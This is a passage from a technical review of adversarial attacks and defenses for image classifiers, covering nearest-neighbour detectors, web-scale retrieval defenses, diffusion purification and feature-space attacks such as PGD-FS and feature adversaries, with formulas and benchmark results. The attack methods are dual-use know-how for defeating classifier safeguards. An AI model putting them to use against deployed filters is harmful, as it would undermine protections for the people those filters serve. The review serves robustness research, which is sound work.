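The DkNN's AUC against PGD similarly fell from 0.868 in Cohen and colleagues' test to 0.512 in Abusnaina and colleagues' test. Cohen and colleagues searched only the last hidden layer, after finding that the DkNN detector performed very poorly with all the layers, while Abusnaina and colleagues searched the output of every block. Differences this large between two tests of the same method exceed most of the improvements these papers report, so a ranking from one paper may not hold in another.

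### Altered copies as neighbours

He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, need no stored images at all. Their detector, BEYOND, makes 50 altered copies of the input, for example by rotating it or shifting its colours, and treats these as its neighbours. It compares them using a second network, trained by self-supervised learning, a method that uses no labels. The training teaches this network to give altered versions of one image similar representations. BEYOND then makes two counts:

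- how many of the copies receive the same label from the second network as the input received from the classifier;
- how many of the copies have a representation close enough to the input's, by cosine similarity.

The detector flags an input if either count is below its threshold. For example, if the classifier labels the input "dog" and the threshold is 40, the detector flags it when the second network labels only 20 of the 50 copies "dog". The researchers set the thresholds so that 5 per cent of clean images fail. This requires no attacked images, so every attack in their tests was new to the detector.

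He and colleagues use a linear approximation to explain why the method works. Let f be the second network, δ the attacker's change and W the alteration, written as a matrix. The attack moves the input's representation by ε = ∇f · δ and the altered copy's by m = ∇f · Wδ. Without the attack, the two representations would nearly coincide, so with it they are at least about ‖ε‖ − ‖m‖ apart. This gap is large if the alteration weakens the attack and the attack moves the input's representation in the second network a long way. They assume both. The second assumption is questionable when the attacker has built δ against the classifier alone, although the label count could still expose the attack if the second network resists it.

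At a budget of 8/255 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, BEYOND had these detection rates:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.2% | 89.8% | 61.1% |
| PGD | 82.8% | 85.9% | 89.8% |
| CW | 91.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| AutoAttack | 93.4% | 90.9% | 84.3% |

Part of the difficulty on ImageNet may come from the second network, which correctly classifies only 68.3 per cent of clean images, compared with 80.9 per cent for the classifier. The two networks will often disagree about clean images, so the defender has to lower the label threshold to keep false alarms at 5 per cent.

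He and colleagues also compared AUCs on CIFAR-10. To match the LNG tests, they used a ResNet-110 network and budgets of 0.05 for FGSM and 0.02 for PGD.

| Detector | Attack used in training | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Same as in the test | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.563 | 0.859 |
| LID | CW only | 0.712 | 0.613 | 0.556 | 0.661 |
| LNG | Same as in the test | 0.999 | 0.914 | 0.840 | 0.988 |
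| LNG | CW only | 0.985 | 0.631 | 0.585 | 0.947 |
| BEYOND | None | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.993 |

The figures for LID and LNG match those that Abusnaina and colleagues had already published, so they are not a second test of either method. BEYOND still has a large advantage on PGD and AutoAttack, and that advantage does not depend on knowing the attack. Its AUCs look better than its detection rates, because a detector that catches only 83 per cent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent can have an AUC as high as 0.991.

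### Class centres, label agreement and layer disagreement

Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 replace individual neighbours with a summary of each class. In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) average the representations of each class's training images at every layer, which gives each class a path of centres through the network. For a new image, they add up the cosine similarities to the centres along each path and flag the image if even the highest total is too low. A clean image should stay near one path, while an attacked one should start near the path of its true class and end near another. The DkNN is based on the same hypothesis.

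On CIFAR-10, the method detected 80.3 per cent of images attacked with AutoPGD at 8/255 when the network was ResNet-20. For ResNet-18, Sun and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 82.8 per cent. They say the method uses no prior information about attacks, but they chose the threshold that best separated the clean images from the attacked ones.

Their other results imply a high false-alarm rate. A vote of three early layers relabels flagged images, while the rest keep the network's label. This lowered ResNet-20's accuracy on clean images from 92.0 per cent for the network alone to 82.8 per cent. Only flagged images can change label, so the detector must have flagged at least 9 per cent of clean images, if the accuracy figure covers all of them. The same reasoning gives at least 12 per cent for ResNet-18. But the vote raised accuracy on attacked images from about 5 per cent to between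 44 and 46 per cent, which fits earlier evidence that attacks disturb the early layers least.

A distance to a class centre can also account for the class's shape, as the Mahalanobis distance does. Lee and colleagues assumed that every class had the same shape. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate shape for each class, using statistical methods that tolerate some corrupted training data. They score an image by its distance to the nearest class, then train a classifier on the scores of clean and attacked images.

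*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) finds the class centre nearest to an input under two different distances and flags the input if the two centres differ. It first scales each representation p and class centre c so that the coordinates are positive and add up to 1. The first distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ cᵢ ln(cᵢ/pᵢ), which responds to small changes spread over many coordinates. The second counts the coordinates where the gap between c and p exceeds a set fraction of the average gap, so it responds to large changes in a few coordinates.

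Suppose p is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the centre for "cat" is (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15), the centre for "dog" is (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2), and the fraction is 0.75. The KL divergence is 0.02 for cat and 0.24 for dog, so cat is nearer. But the second distance counts all four gaps for cat, because they are equal, and only one for dog, so dog is nearer by that measure. The two distances disagree, and the detector raises an alarm. To prevent such disagreements on clean images, Li and Shoukry fine-tune the network, using only clean images, until both distances are usually smallest for the right class.

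They also prove that no change within a given limit can make both distances favour the attacker's class if the centres of the true class and the attacker's class are far enough apart in some coordinate. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, about two-thirds of the test images met the theorem's conditions. The detector caught every attack on those images and 42 per cent of attacks on the rest. A defender cannot use the theorem to certify an incoming image, because checking the condition requires knowing the image's true class. The limit also applies to changes in the representation, so the theorem covers a pixel budget only if the network has a known Lipschitz constant.

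An extended version, KoALA⁺, adds coordinates that encode the class and a third check based on cosine similarity. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 96 per cent of its alarms were real (a precision of 0.96), and it caught 97 per cent of attacks. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, those figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 4 per cent. At that rate, if one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 2 per cent of alarms would be real.

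In a separate comparison at the same budget, Li and Shoukry counted only images that the detector had accepted before the attack. KoALA⁺ then caught 71 per cent of PGD, 74 per cent of FGSM and 69 per cent of CW images. This rule excludes only the clean images that raise false alarms, and they are too few to explain the drop from 97 per cent. Two older detectors were much less consistent across attacks. Feature Squeezing, which checks whether simplifying an image changes the prediction, caught every PGD image but only 5 per cent of FGSM images. MagNet, which uses networks trained to reconstruct clean images, caught 55 per cent of FGSM images and no PGD images.

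Other detectors look for disagreement among the network's own layers. *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection* (Nwaigwe, Carboni and colleagues, 2023) traces each prediction back through the network to build a graph, then compares three quantities calculated from it with their values for the training set. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) builds a graph with only four nodes, each a vector of 128 numbers that summarises one stage of the network. More similar vectors have stronger links. A small network combines the vectors with a measure of how much linked stages disagree, and outputs the probability of an attack.

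Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested whether such a detector still works after the classifier it protects is replaced, using three replacements on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN. Reusing the detector unchanged gave an average AUC of 0.299, well below chance, because the new network's features did not match those the detector had learned from. Training a new detector from scratch gave 0.840. Their method, which reached 0.877, keeps the old detector and trains a small adapter to correct the new network's features, using the old network's features as a reference. With only 1 per cent of the training data, training from scratch did better, at 0.789 compared with 0.764 for the adapter. The adapter also requires the defender to run both networks on every image.

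The detectors were trained on PGD and tested on FGSM, PGD and variants of AutoPGD and CW, all modified to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. An AUC of 0.877 here may therefore indicate a better detector than a higher AUC against attacks designed only to fool the classifier. Accuracy at the fixed threshold was only 70.8 per cent, so the detector ranked images considerably better than it classified them.

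LID is missing from the main comparisons in these recent papers. Sun and colleagues compare their method with ordinary and adversarial training, Li and Shoukry with Feature Squeezing and MagNet, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far with variants of their own detector. So the results do not show whether the newer detectors would catch more attacks than LID on the same images.

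## Replacing an image with its neighbours from a web-scale database

A detector can reject an attacked image, but it doesn't give the defender a label. One way to recover a label is to classify similar stored photographs instead, since these lie on the image manifold even if the input does not. In the simplest version, an attacker can change the predicted label only by changing which photographs the search returns.

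### Combining the features of retrieved images

Zhao and Cho (2018) described an early version, RaCNN, in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*. A pretrained network finds the 5 or 10 stored images nearest to the input, and a second network, φ, computes a vector for the input and for each neighbour. The neighbours' vectors define a convex hull, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to 1. For three vectors in a plane, the hull is the triangle with corners at those vectors. Zhao and Cho treat the hull as a local approximation to the image manifold and pass only a point inside it to the final classifier.

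Finding the point of the hull closest to the input would need an expensive calculation for every image, so the network learns to choose the weights. With x′ₖ as the k-th neighbour, the score and weight are

βₖ = φ(x′ₖ)ᵀ U φ(x), αₖ = exp(βₖ) / Σⱼ exp(βⱼ)

where training sets the matrix U. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier receives Σ αₖ φ(x′ₖ), so the input influences the choice of neighbours and their weights, but its own features never reach the classifier.

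Training images cover only a few points of each hull, so the classifier can still perform badly at the rest. Zhao and Cho therefore add "local mixup", which mixes the neighbours' vectors and their labels using the same random weights. For a point that is 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog, the classifier's output should then have the same proportions.

With ten neighbours and local mixup, RaCNN had 80.80 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 85.15 for a plain network. Under an FGSM attack with a root-mean-square change of 0.01 per pixel value, it had 53 per cent, compared with 14.05. The gain was much smaller on ImageNet, where Zhao and Cho counted an answer as right if the true label was among the top five predictions. An FGSM attack of the same size cut RaCNN's accuracy from 77.68 to 20.17 per cent, and the plain network's from 88.98 to 15. Against BIM, RaCNN had 77.28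 per cent accuracy at a root-mean-square change of 0.003 but only 17.67 per cent at 0.006.

Zhao and Cho call this a retrieval attack because the attacker has the network that supplies the search features, though not the database. But the attack is defense-unaware, because it targets that network's original classifier and is not designed to control which neighbours are retrieved. Zhao and Cho also suggest that the search adds robustness because gradients cannot pass through it, though this may only prevent the attack from finding a weakness that is still there.

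### Searching up to 50 billion images

Zhao and Cho searched about a million images or fewer. Dubey and colleagues searched far more and trained nothing new. They used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer ImageNet classifier, with four kinds of database:

- the 1.28 million ImageNet training images;
- YFCC-100M, a public collection of 100 million photographs from Flickr;
- up to 50 billion public images picked at random from a social media website;
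- up to a billion images from the same website, each with at least one of 1,500 hashtags that match ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The defense has five steps, of which the defender carries out the first three in advance.

1. ResNet-50 processes every stored image. One of its late layers outputs 2,048 grids of 7 × 7 numbers, or 100,352 numbers per image.
2. The defender averages each grid, which leaves 2,048 numbers, and reduces these to 256 with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which images vary most.
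3. The database stores this vector together with the network's softmax output for the image.
4. When a new image arrives, the defender computes its 256 numbers and finds the K = 50 stored vectors closest to it by Euclidean distance.
5. The defender takes a weighted average of the 50 stored softmax outputs and returns the class with the highest average.

The hashtags are used only to select images, so the database needs no human labels. But without such labels, any mistake the network makes about a stored photograph is included in the average.

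Dubey and colleagues compare three ways of weighting the neighbours. Uniform weighting gives each one 1/K. The other two give more weight to neighbours that the network classifies confidently, because a search sometimes returns a photograph that belongs to none of the 1,000 classes, and its softmax output is then spread thinly over many of them. The entropy weight of a softmax output s over C classes is

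w = |log C + Σ s_c log s_c|

which is zero when all classes are equally likely. The diversity weight compares the largest value, ŝ₁, with each of the next M values:

w = Σ (ŝ₁ − ŝₘ)ᴾ, summed from m = 2 to M + 1

Dubey and colleagues use M = 20 and P = 3. In a three-class example with M = 2 and P = 3, a neighbour with output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gets a weight of 0.5³ + 0.6³ = 0.341, and one with output (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) gets 0.1³ + 0.1³ = 0.002. The first neighbour therefore counts about 170 times as much as the second, compared with about 31 times as much under the entropy weight.

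Such large ratios let one confident neighbour outweigh many uncertain ones. If one neighbour has an output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and six have (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), uniform weighting chooses the second class and diversity weighting chooses the first. This helps when the uncertain neighbours are irrelevant photographs, but it also means an attacker may need the search to return only a few confident neighbours of the wrong class.

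### Accuracy on ImageNet

The main tests used ten steps of PGD with a normalised l2 perturbation size of 0.06. For an image whose root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, this is a root-mean-square change of 0.03, or nearly eight of the 256 brightness levels. The table gives accuracy with diversity weighting, which did best on the two largest databases.

| Database | Clean images | Attack built on the defender's ResNet-50 | Attack built on ResNet-18 |
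|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet training set, 1.28 million | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| YFCC-100M, 100 million | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| Random images, 50 billion | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |
| Hashtag-selected images, 1 billion | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |

With a billion selected images, the defense raises accuracy on attacked images from 3.8 to 46.2 per cent and lowers accuracy on clean images by 8 percentage points. Dubey and colleagues call the first attack "gray-box", although it does not use the database.

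Adversarial images built against ResNet-18 fool the undefended ResNet-50 almost as often as images built against ResNet-50 itself, but the defense recovers many more of their labels. This is likely because the search uses ResNet-50's features, which attacks on ResNet-50 disturb more than attacks on a different network do.

Other defenses reached similar accuracy without the database. Dubey and colleagues list an older one that averages the network's predictions over several crops of the image and needs no stored photographs. Its accuracy was 45.6 per cent under the ResNet-50 attack and 65.2 per cent on clean images. Under the ResNet-18 attack, two other input transformations beat the billion-image database. Image quilting, which rebuilds the input from small patches of clean images, had 61.8 per cent accuracy, and total variation minimisation, which smooths the input, had 59.7 per cent. RaCNN,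 tested with a smaller network, had 25.9 per cent under the gray-box attack.

All these figures come from attacks that ignore the defense, and simple transformations can do much worse against attacks that account for it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two such transformations on 60 web-shop pages that an AI agent had to read. When the attack accounted for the transformation, accuracy fell from 40.0 to 8.3 per cent with JPEG compression and from 39.6 to 12.1 per cent with added Gaussian noise.

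Ten steps is also a short attack, and accuracy can fall further under a longer one. An abstract in the research archive CPS-VO describes an ImageNet defense with 55.7 per cent accuracy under ten steps of white-box PGD and 42.6 per cent under 2,000 steps.

Dubey and colleagues argue that their figures overstate the attacker's success because many of the remaining errors confuse similar classes, such as a golden retriever and a labrador, which does not help an attacker who wants to pass off a forbidden image as harmless. This is a fair point for a content filter, but the tests did not let the attacker choose which wrong label the model would give. An attacker with a particular goal would aim for an unrelated class, and Dubey and colleagues recommend testing with randomly chosen targets.

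### Database size, selection and layer depth

Dubey and colleagues varied the size of the database from a million to a billion images and found that each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy, a log-linear trend. Going from the ImageNet training set to a billion selected images takes 9.6 doublings and adds 17.6 points under the gray-box attack, or about 1.8 per doubling. This is only a rough rate, because the two collections differ in content as well as size. If that rate continued, the defense would need a database of about 80 trillion images to match the plain network's accuracy on clean images.

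At equal size, hashtag-selected databases beat random ones by 1 to 4 points. That is too little to explain why a billion selected images did better than 50 billion random ones, since a 50-fold increase should have added about 10 points. Much of the difference probably comes from the heavier compression of the vectors in the largest database, where Dubey and colleagues used a different pooling method and stored the numbers at lower precision to save space.

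The number of neighbours, K, mattered less. Accuracy rose with K and levelled off at about 50. Averaging the softmax outputs also had little advantage over letting each neighbour vote for its top class. With uniform weights on the billion-image database, voting did slightly better under the gray-box attack, at 41.8 per cent compared with 41.5, but averaging did better with diversity weights, at 46.2 compared with 43.7.

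Dubey and colleagues also compared features from four depths of ResNet-50. Later features generally gave better accuracy, but earlier ones lost less accuracy as the perturbation grew. Tests of the DkNN showed the same trade-off, and using a billion images did not remove it.

### Attacks that take the search into account

Dubey and colleagues designed two defense-aware attacks. In both, the attacker looks up the input's 50 neighbours in their own database, keeps that list fixed, and takes ten steps.

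The prediction attack, PGD-PR, adds the neighbours' losses to the ordinary one:

x* = x + ε · sign[∇ₓ L(h(x), y) + γ Σ ∇ₓ′ L(h(x′), y)]

Here h is the classifier, the sum runs over the neighbours x′, and γ is 0.05. The attack cannot change the neighbours' stored predictions. Its second term adds the kind of perturbation to the input that would make the network misclassify the neighbours if applied to them. This affects the defense only if the perturbation also changes which neighbours are retrieved.

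The feature attack, PGD-FS, goes after the search directly. It moves the input's representation g(x) away from those of its neighbours:

x* = x + ε · sign[∇ₓ Σ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²]

The formula in the paper takes the gradient with respect to the neighbours' pixels instead of the input x. Following it literally would tend to pull the input towards its neighbours, so an implementation of the attack should use the gradient with respect to x.

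In the white-box test, the attacker had the network, the feature extractor and the same billion images as the defender. Dubey and colleagues report that the defense offers only limited robustness against this attacker and conclude that it breaks in a pure white-box setting.

Neither attack is as strong as it could be. PGD-FS pushes the input away from its original neighbours but not towards any particular wrong class. It does not update the list of neighbours as the input moves, so a photograph of a golden retriever could end up among other photographs of golden retrievers. An attack that updated the list or aimed at stored examples of another class would probably lower accuracy further.

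### Whether a private database is a practical safeguard

Dubey and colleagues then gave the attacker less information. In one test, the defender had 500 million images and the attacker had a random subset of them. Accuracy under PGD-FS fell as the subset grew. In another, each side had 500 million images, and the researchers varied the overlap between the two databases. Accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap grew, but the defense remained effective when the overlap was small.

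From this they argue that secrecy can protect a real system. They concede that such "security-by-obfuscation" fails against a true white-box attacker, but think it would be hard for anyone to obtain the same hundreds of millions of images as the defender. Small overlaps are realistic. For example, two people who each drew a billion images at random from a pool of 50 billion would share about 20 million, or 2 per cent of each set. A defender with a large enough pool could also change databases after a leak.

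The weakness of the argument is that the attacker may not need the same images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, notes that an attacker could build a substitute database. The overlap test covers a substitute with different images, but only for PGD-FS, and the way PGD-FS works may explain why overlap mattered so much. In feature space, the gradient of its objective is

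2K · (g(x) − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average representation of the K neighbours. The attack therefore moves the input directly away from the average of 50 particular photographs. With another database, those 50 photographs and their average would be different, so the attack would push in a somewhat different direction.

An attacker who wanted the label "school bus" could aim for the part of feature space where school buses lie. The average representation of thousands of school bus images is nearly the same whichever thousands the attacker collects, and the attacker could find them using hashtags based on ImageNet's public class names. Dubey and colleagues did not test such an attack. Their results show that PGD-FS depends on having the defender's images, but they don't show that every attack does. A later re-test of the defense on MNIST used a small database of digits, so it cannot settle the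 question for a billion photographs.

An attacker who can query the system repeatedly might not need a database. The boundary attack uses only the system's final labels, so it doesn't need a gradient through the search. It starts from an image that the system already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small steps, rejecting any step that restores the right label. Zhao and Cho found RaCNN more robust to this attack than to the other four they tried, though on ImageNet they ran it on only 200 images. Dubey and colleagues ran no query attack. A service can also limit the number of queries or look for long series of nearly identical images, which would slow an attacker down.

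Dubey and colleagues also mention that a defender could randomise the database. An attacker could then submit the same image repeatedly. If each random selection of photographs gave the right label with probability 0.9, ten submissions would produce at least one wrong label with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, make this point about randomised defenses in general, and note that testing each image only once understates the risk.

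An attacker can also add images to a database gathered from a public website. Someone could post photographs under the right hashtags, altered so that the defender's network misclassifies them. A few such photographs among a billion would affect the result only if they were close neighbours of the image under attack, but the attacker can design them to be.

### Storage and search

At four bytes per number, a vector of 256 numbers takes about one kilobyte, so a billion images need about 1 terabyte and 50 billion need about 51. If the defender keeps all 1,000 softmax values for each image, the stored predictions take 4 terabytes per billion images, which is more than the vectors take. Keeping only the 20 largest values, with their class numbers, would cut this to about 0.12 terabytes. Compressing the vectors to one bit per number would fit 50 billion of them in 1.6 terabytes, but the search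 would be less precise.

Building the database requires running every stored image through the network once. A processor that handles 1,000 images a second would need about 12 days for a billion images and 19 months for 50 billion, though many processors can share the work. The defender has to repeat this process whenever the network changes, because the stored vectors and predictions came from the old network.

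After that, each query takes one pass through the network, a search lasting milliseconds, and 50 lookups, so the running cost is modest for a company that already operates an image search system. For anyone else, the main obstacle is collecting and storing the photographs, a step that an adversarially trained network does not require.

### Generative models in place of stored images

Projection can also use a generative model instead of a database. In this approach, called adversarial purification, the model learns what natural images look like, and the defender uses it to turn the input into a similar image before classifying it. Dubey and colleagues cite two early examples, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. Most later work uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

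The best-known method, DiffPure, dates from 2022. It first mixes the input x with random noise ε,

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

and then has a diffusion model remove the noise over many steps. A smaller α adds more noise, which hides more of the attacker's change but also more of the image. The classifier itself stays the same. DiffPure replaces the database's storage with computing time, because each step is a pass through a large network.

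DiffPure's designers reported 70.64 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Attacking the whole system requires backpropagating through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, so they approximated the gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned that method, and *ADBM* (2024) found that later tests still used incomplete gradients, too few steps or too few random samples.

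Three recent evaluations go further. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, gave the attacker the exact random noise that the purifier would use. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected several errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients. They purified each attacked image ten times and counted the attack as successful if any of the ten gave a wrong label. They also tested a majority vote. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, saved the intermediate images and recomputed each step to get exact gradients with constant memory. They averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications.

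| Test of diffusion purification on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| DiffPure's designers, approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, six noise settings | 42.16 to 49.02% |
| Liu and Wei, attacker knows the noise | 23.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues, worst of ten purifications | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote of ten | 39.45% |
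| Du and colleagues, average of 50 purifications | 42.75% |

The tests use different classifiers and purifier settings, so small differences between their results mean little. The lowest figures come from conditions that favour the attacker. A defender can keep the noise unpredictable by drawing it afresh for every query, which is harder to do with a stored database. However, an attacker who can resubmit an image gets closer to the worst-of-ten result. Even the averaged and majority-vote figures are far below the 75.28 per cent of the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench.

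On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, Du and colleagues tested DiffPure on 100 images and measured a robust accuracy of 22 per cent with one classifier and 34 per cent with another. The DiffPure paper had reported 40.93 and 44.39 per cent. Kassis and colleagues measured 12 to 21 per cent for the worst of eight purifications and at most 33 per cent for a majority vote.

These tests also cast doubt on projection as an explanation. If purification returned an attacked image to the manifold near its original, the result should be closer to the clean image than the attacked one. Liu and Wei found that purification on CIFAR-10 instead raised the average l2 distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64 and lowered a standard measure of visual similarity from 0.965 to 0.796. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise reports that purification seldom restores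 the original response and more often smooths or redirects the attacker's change. Kassis and colleagues argue that the diffusion model is itself a neural network that an attacker can mislead, so its output need not be a natural image of the right class.

Liu and Wei offer a different explanation, which they call compression. With the noise fixed, purification shrank a small ball of images around the input from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The attacker's change shrinks too, so it is less likely to cross a decision boundary. Across several purifiers, stronger compression correlated with higher robust accuracy.

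The same explanation may fit neighbour replacement better than the idea of projection does. The 50 retrieved photographs are not reconstructions of the original either. They protect the label if every small change to the input retrieves nearly the same 50, and the defense fails once a permitted change can retrieve different ones.

Like databases, generative models depend on the right data. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with purifiers trained on different datasets. Under attack, the classifier's accuracy was 7.65 per cent with a purifier trained on pictures of food, 35.48 per cent with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and slightly higher, at 37.89 per cent, with one trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

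Kassis and colleagues' most successful attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise does not hide well. This low-frequency attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to zero on ImageNet and to at most 3.13 per cent on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote. The attack limits perceptual distance instead of a pixel norm, so these results aren't directly comparable with the others. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network behind the purifier did no better, with 0.78 per cent accuracy.

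Papers on some newer purifiers report much better results. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) gradually moves the input towards a combination of denoised versions, some made at high noise levels to preserve overall structure and some at low levels to preserve detail. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy was 88.27 per cent under PGD with approximate gradients, but 71.09 per cent when the attack computed gradients through the whole purification process. A variant that also learns from examples of adversarial changes kept 87.50 per cent accuracy in the stricter test, and 90.10 per cent under the low-frequency attack that reduced DiffPure's accuracy to zero.

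The stricter test used 128 images and the low-frequency test 64, so sampling error alone is about 3 to 4 percentage points. The stricter test also relied on AutoAttack, which tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defenses according to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), although Wesego and Rooshenas adapted the attack to average over the purifier's randomness. MimicDiffusion, another purifier, scored similarly high in its original tests, with 92.67 per cent on CIFAR-10, but Kassis and colleagues found that those tests had left out the gradients through which the input guides the purifier. With those gradients restored, accuracy fell to 25.78 per cent by majority vote and 2.73 per cent in the worst case.

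## Attacks on hidden representations that defeat nearest-neighbour classifiers

To fool a nearest-neighbour classifier, an attacker has to change which stored examples lie closest to the input. PGD-FS, the feature attack on the web-scale database, was designed to do this by pushing the input away from its original neighbours. The attacks below instead pull the input's representation towards stored examples of a wrong class. One of them reduced the DkNN's accuracy on MNIST to zero.

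### Why a neighbour vote gives no useful gradient

With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a kNN classifier returns the sign of

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ · 1[‖x − uᵢ‖ ≤ d_k(x)]

Here uᵢ is a stored example, yᵢ is its label, and d_k(x) is the distance from the input to its k-th nearest neighbour. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose k is 3 and the four closest examples are two cats at distances 1.0 and 1.2 and two dogs at 1.5 and 1.7. The vote is two to one for "cat". A tiny change to the image alters all four distances, but the three nearest examples stay the same, so f doesn't change and its gradient is zero. The label changes only when the second dog becomes closer than one of the cats, and at that point f jumps and has no gradient.

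An attacker can instead use the geometry of the classifier. Each possible set of k nearest neighbours has its own region of space, and the label is constant within it. For Euclidean distance the regions have flat sides, which makes it fairly easy to calculate the closest point in any one of them. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) describes an attack that moves the input to the nearest region with a different label. When k is 1 there is one region per stored example, and the attack can find the smallest change that alters the label. The number of regions grows very quickly with k. With 2,000 stored images and k = 5 there could be about 265 trillion, so the attack checks only a few nearby ones. It also doesn't work on the DkNN, because regions that have flat sides in feature space don't have them in pixel space.

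The kNN vote can be rewritten exactly in a form that has gradients. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) turns a two-class kNN classifier into a three-layer network to explain its predictions. The network needs one unit for every pair of stored examples from opposite classes, or a million units for 1,000 images per class.

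Most attackers use a smooth approximation of the nearest-neighbour vote. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) points out that this cannot find the smallest change that fools the classifier, so the sizes reported for these attacks are upper limits on the change an attacker needs.

### Matching the representation of a guide image

One early attack avoids the vote altogether. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image I_s and a guide image I_g from another class, and searched for a slightly altered source image with nearly the same representation as the guide:

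minimise ‖φ(I) − φ(I_g)‖² subject to ‖I − I_s‖∞ < δ

Here φ is the network up to the chosen layer. This distance changes smoothly with the pixels, so an ordinary gradient method can reduce it. Sabour and colleagues called the results feature adversaries. They usually set δ to 10 of the 256 brightness levels, and at that setting they could see little or no trace of the guide.

In a test on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and a late layer of Caffenet, the network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 per cent of cases and never gave it the source's. The altered image had exactly the same three nearest neighbours as its guide in 71 per cent of pairs, and shared at least two of them in 95 per cent. For GoogLeNet, another network, the neighbour figures were 87 and 100 per cent.

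Sabour and colleagues also tested whether the altered representations were outliers among the guide's neighbours. By two measures they were typical of natural images, whereas the representations of adversarial images built only to change the label were less typical of their neighbours. An attacker who targets the features can therefore avoid producing the unusual representations that many neighbour-based defenses are designed to detect.

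Early layers were harder to manipulate than late ones. At δ = 10, the attack reduced the distance between source and guide to 12 per cent of its original value at the late layer, but only to 66 per cent at the second convolutional layer. The attack also worked on a network with random weights, leaving 26 per cent of the distance at the late layer, so training is not the only cause of the vulnerability.

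Papernot and McDaniel tried this attack on the DkNN, assuming an attacker who knows the training set. They targeted the first layer, because a close match there should carry through to all the later ones. They chose as the guide the image from another class whose first-layer representation was closest to the input's. The attack succeeded on 19.6 per cent of MNIST digits at an l-infinity budget of 0.3, and on 70.0 per cent of SVHN house numbers at 0.1.

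In the successful SVHN attacks they examined, the digit had become ambiguous or recognisable as a different digit, so they did not regard the result as a defeat. They concluded that an attacker often has to change an image's meaning to fool the DkNN, and that l-infinity budgets are a questionable measure because they allow such changes.

This explanation is weaker for MNIST. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network still classified most digits correctly at the same budget, so changes of that size need not make digits unreadable. The attack was also poorly suited to hand-drawn characters. Sabour and colleagues had warned that it did not always work well on them and sometimes needed changes large enough for the guide image to show through. The visible changes may therefore be due as much to the attack as to the DkNN.

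Sitawarin and Wagner argued in 2019 that an attacker doesn't need to match a guide at the first layer, only to get enough neighbours of the wrong class. On MNIST, an attacker could lose all 75 votes at the first layer and still win with 151 of the 225 votes from the other three. A near match at the first layer also does not guarantee a near match at later layers, because they can magnify the remaining difference.

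### A smooth vote summed over the layers

Sitawarin and Wagner's own attack begins with a set of guide samples x₁, …, x_m. A simple approach would be to minimise the weighted sum of their squared distances to the altered image z + δ:

Σᵢ wᵢ ‖xᵢ − (z + δ)‖²

The weight wᵢ is 1 for guides of the attacker's chosen class and −1 for guides of the true class. A guide votes only if its distance is at most η, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, and reducing its distance further does not help the attack. Weighting by class alone therefore wastes optimisation on guides that already vote and on guides too far away ever to vote.

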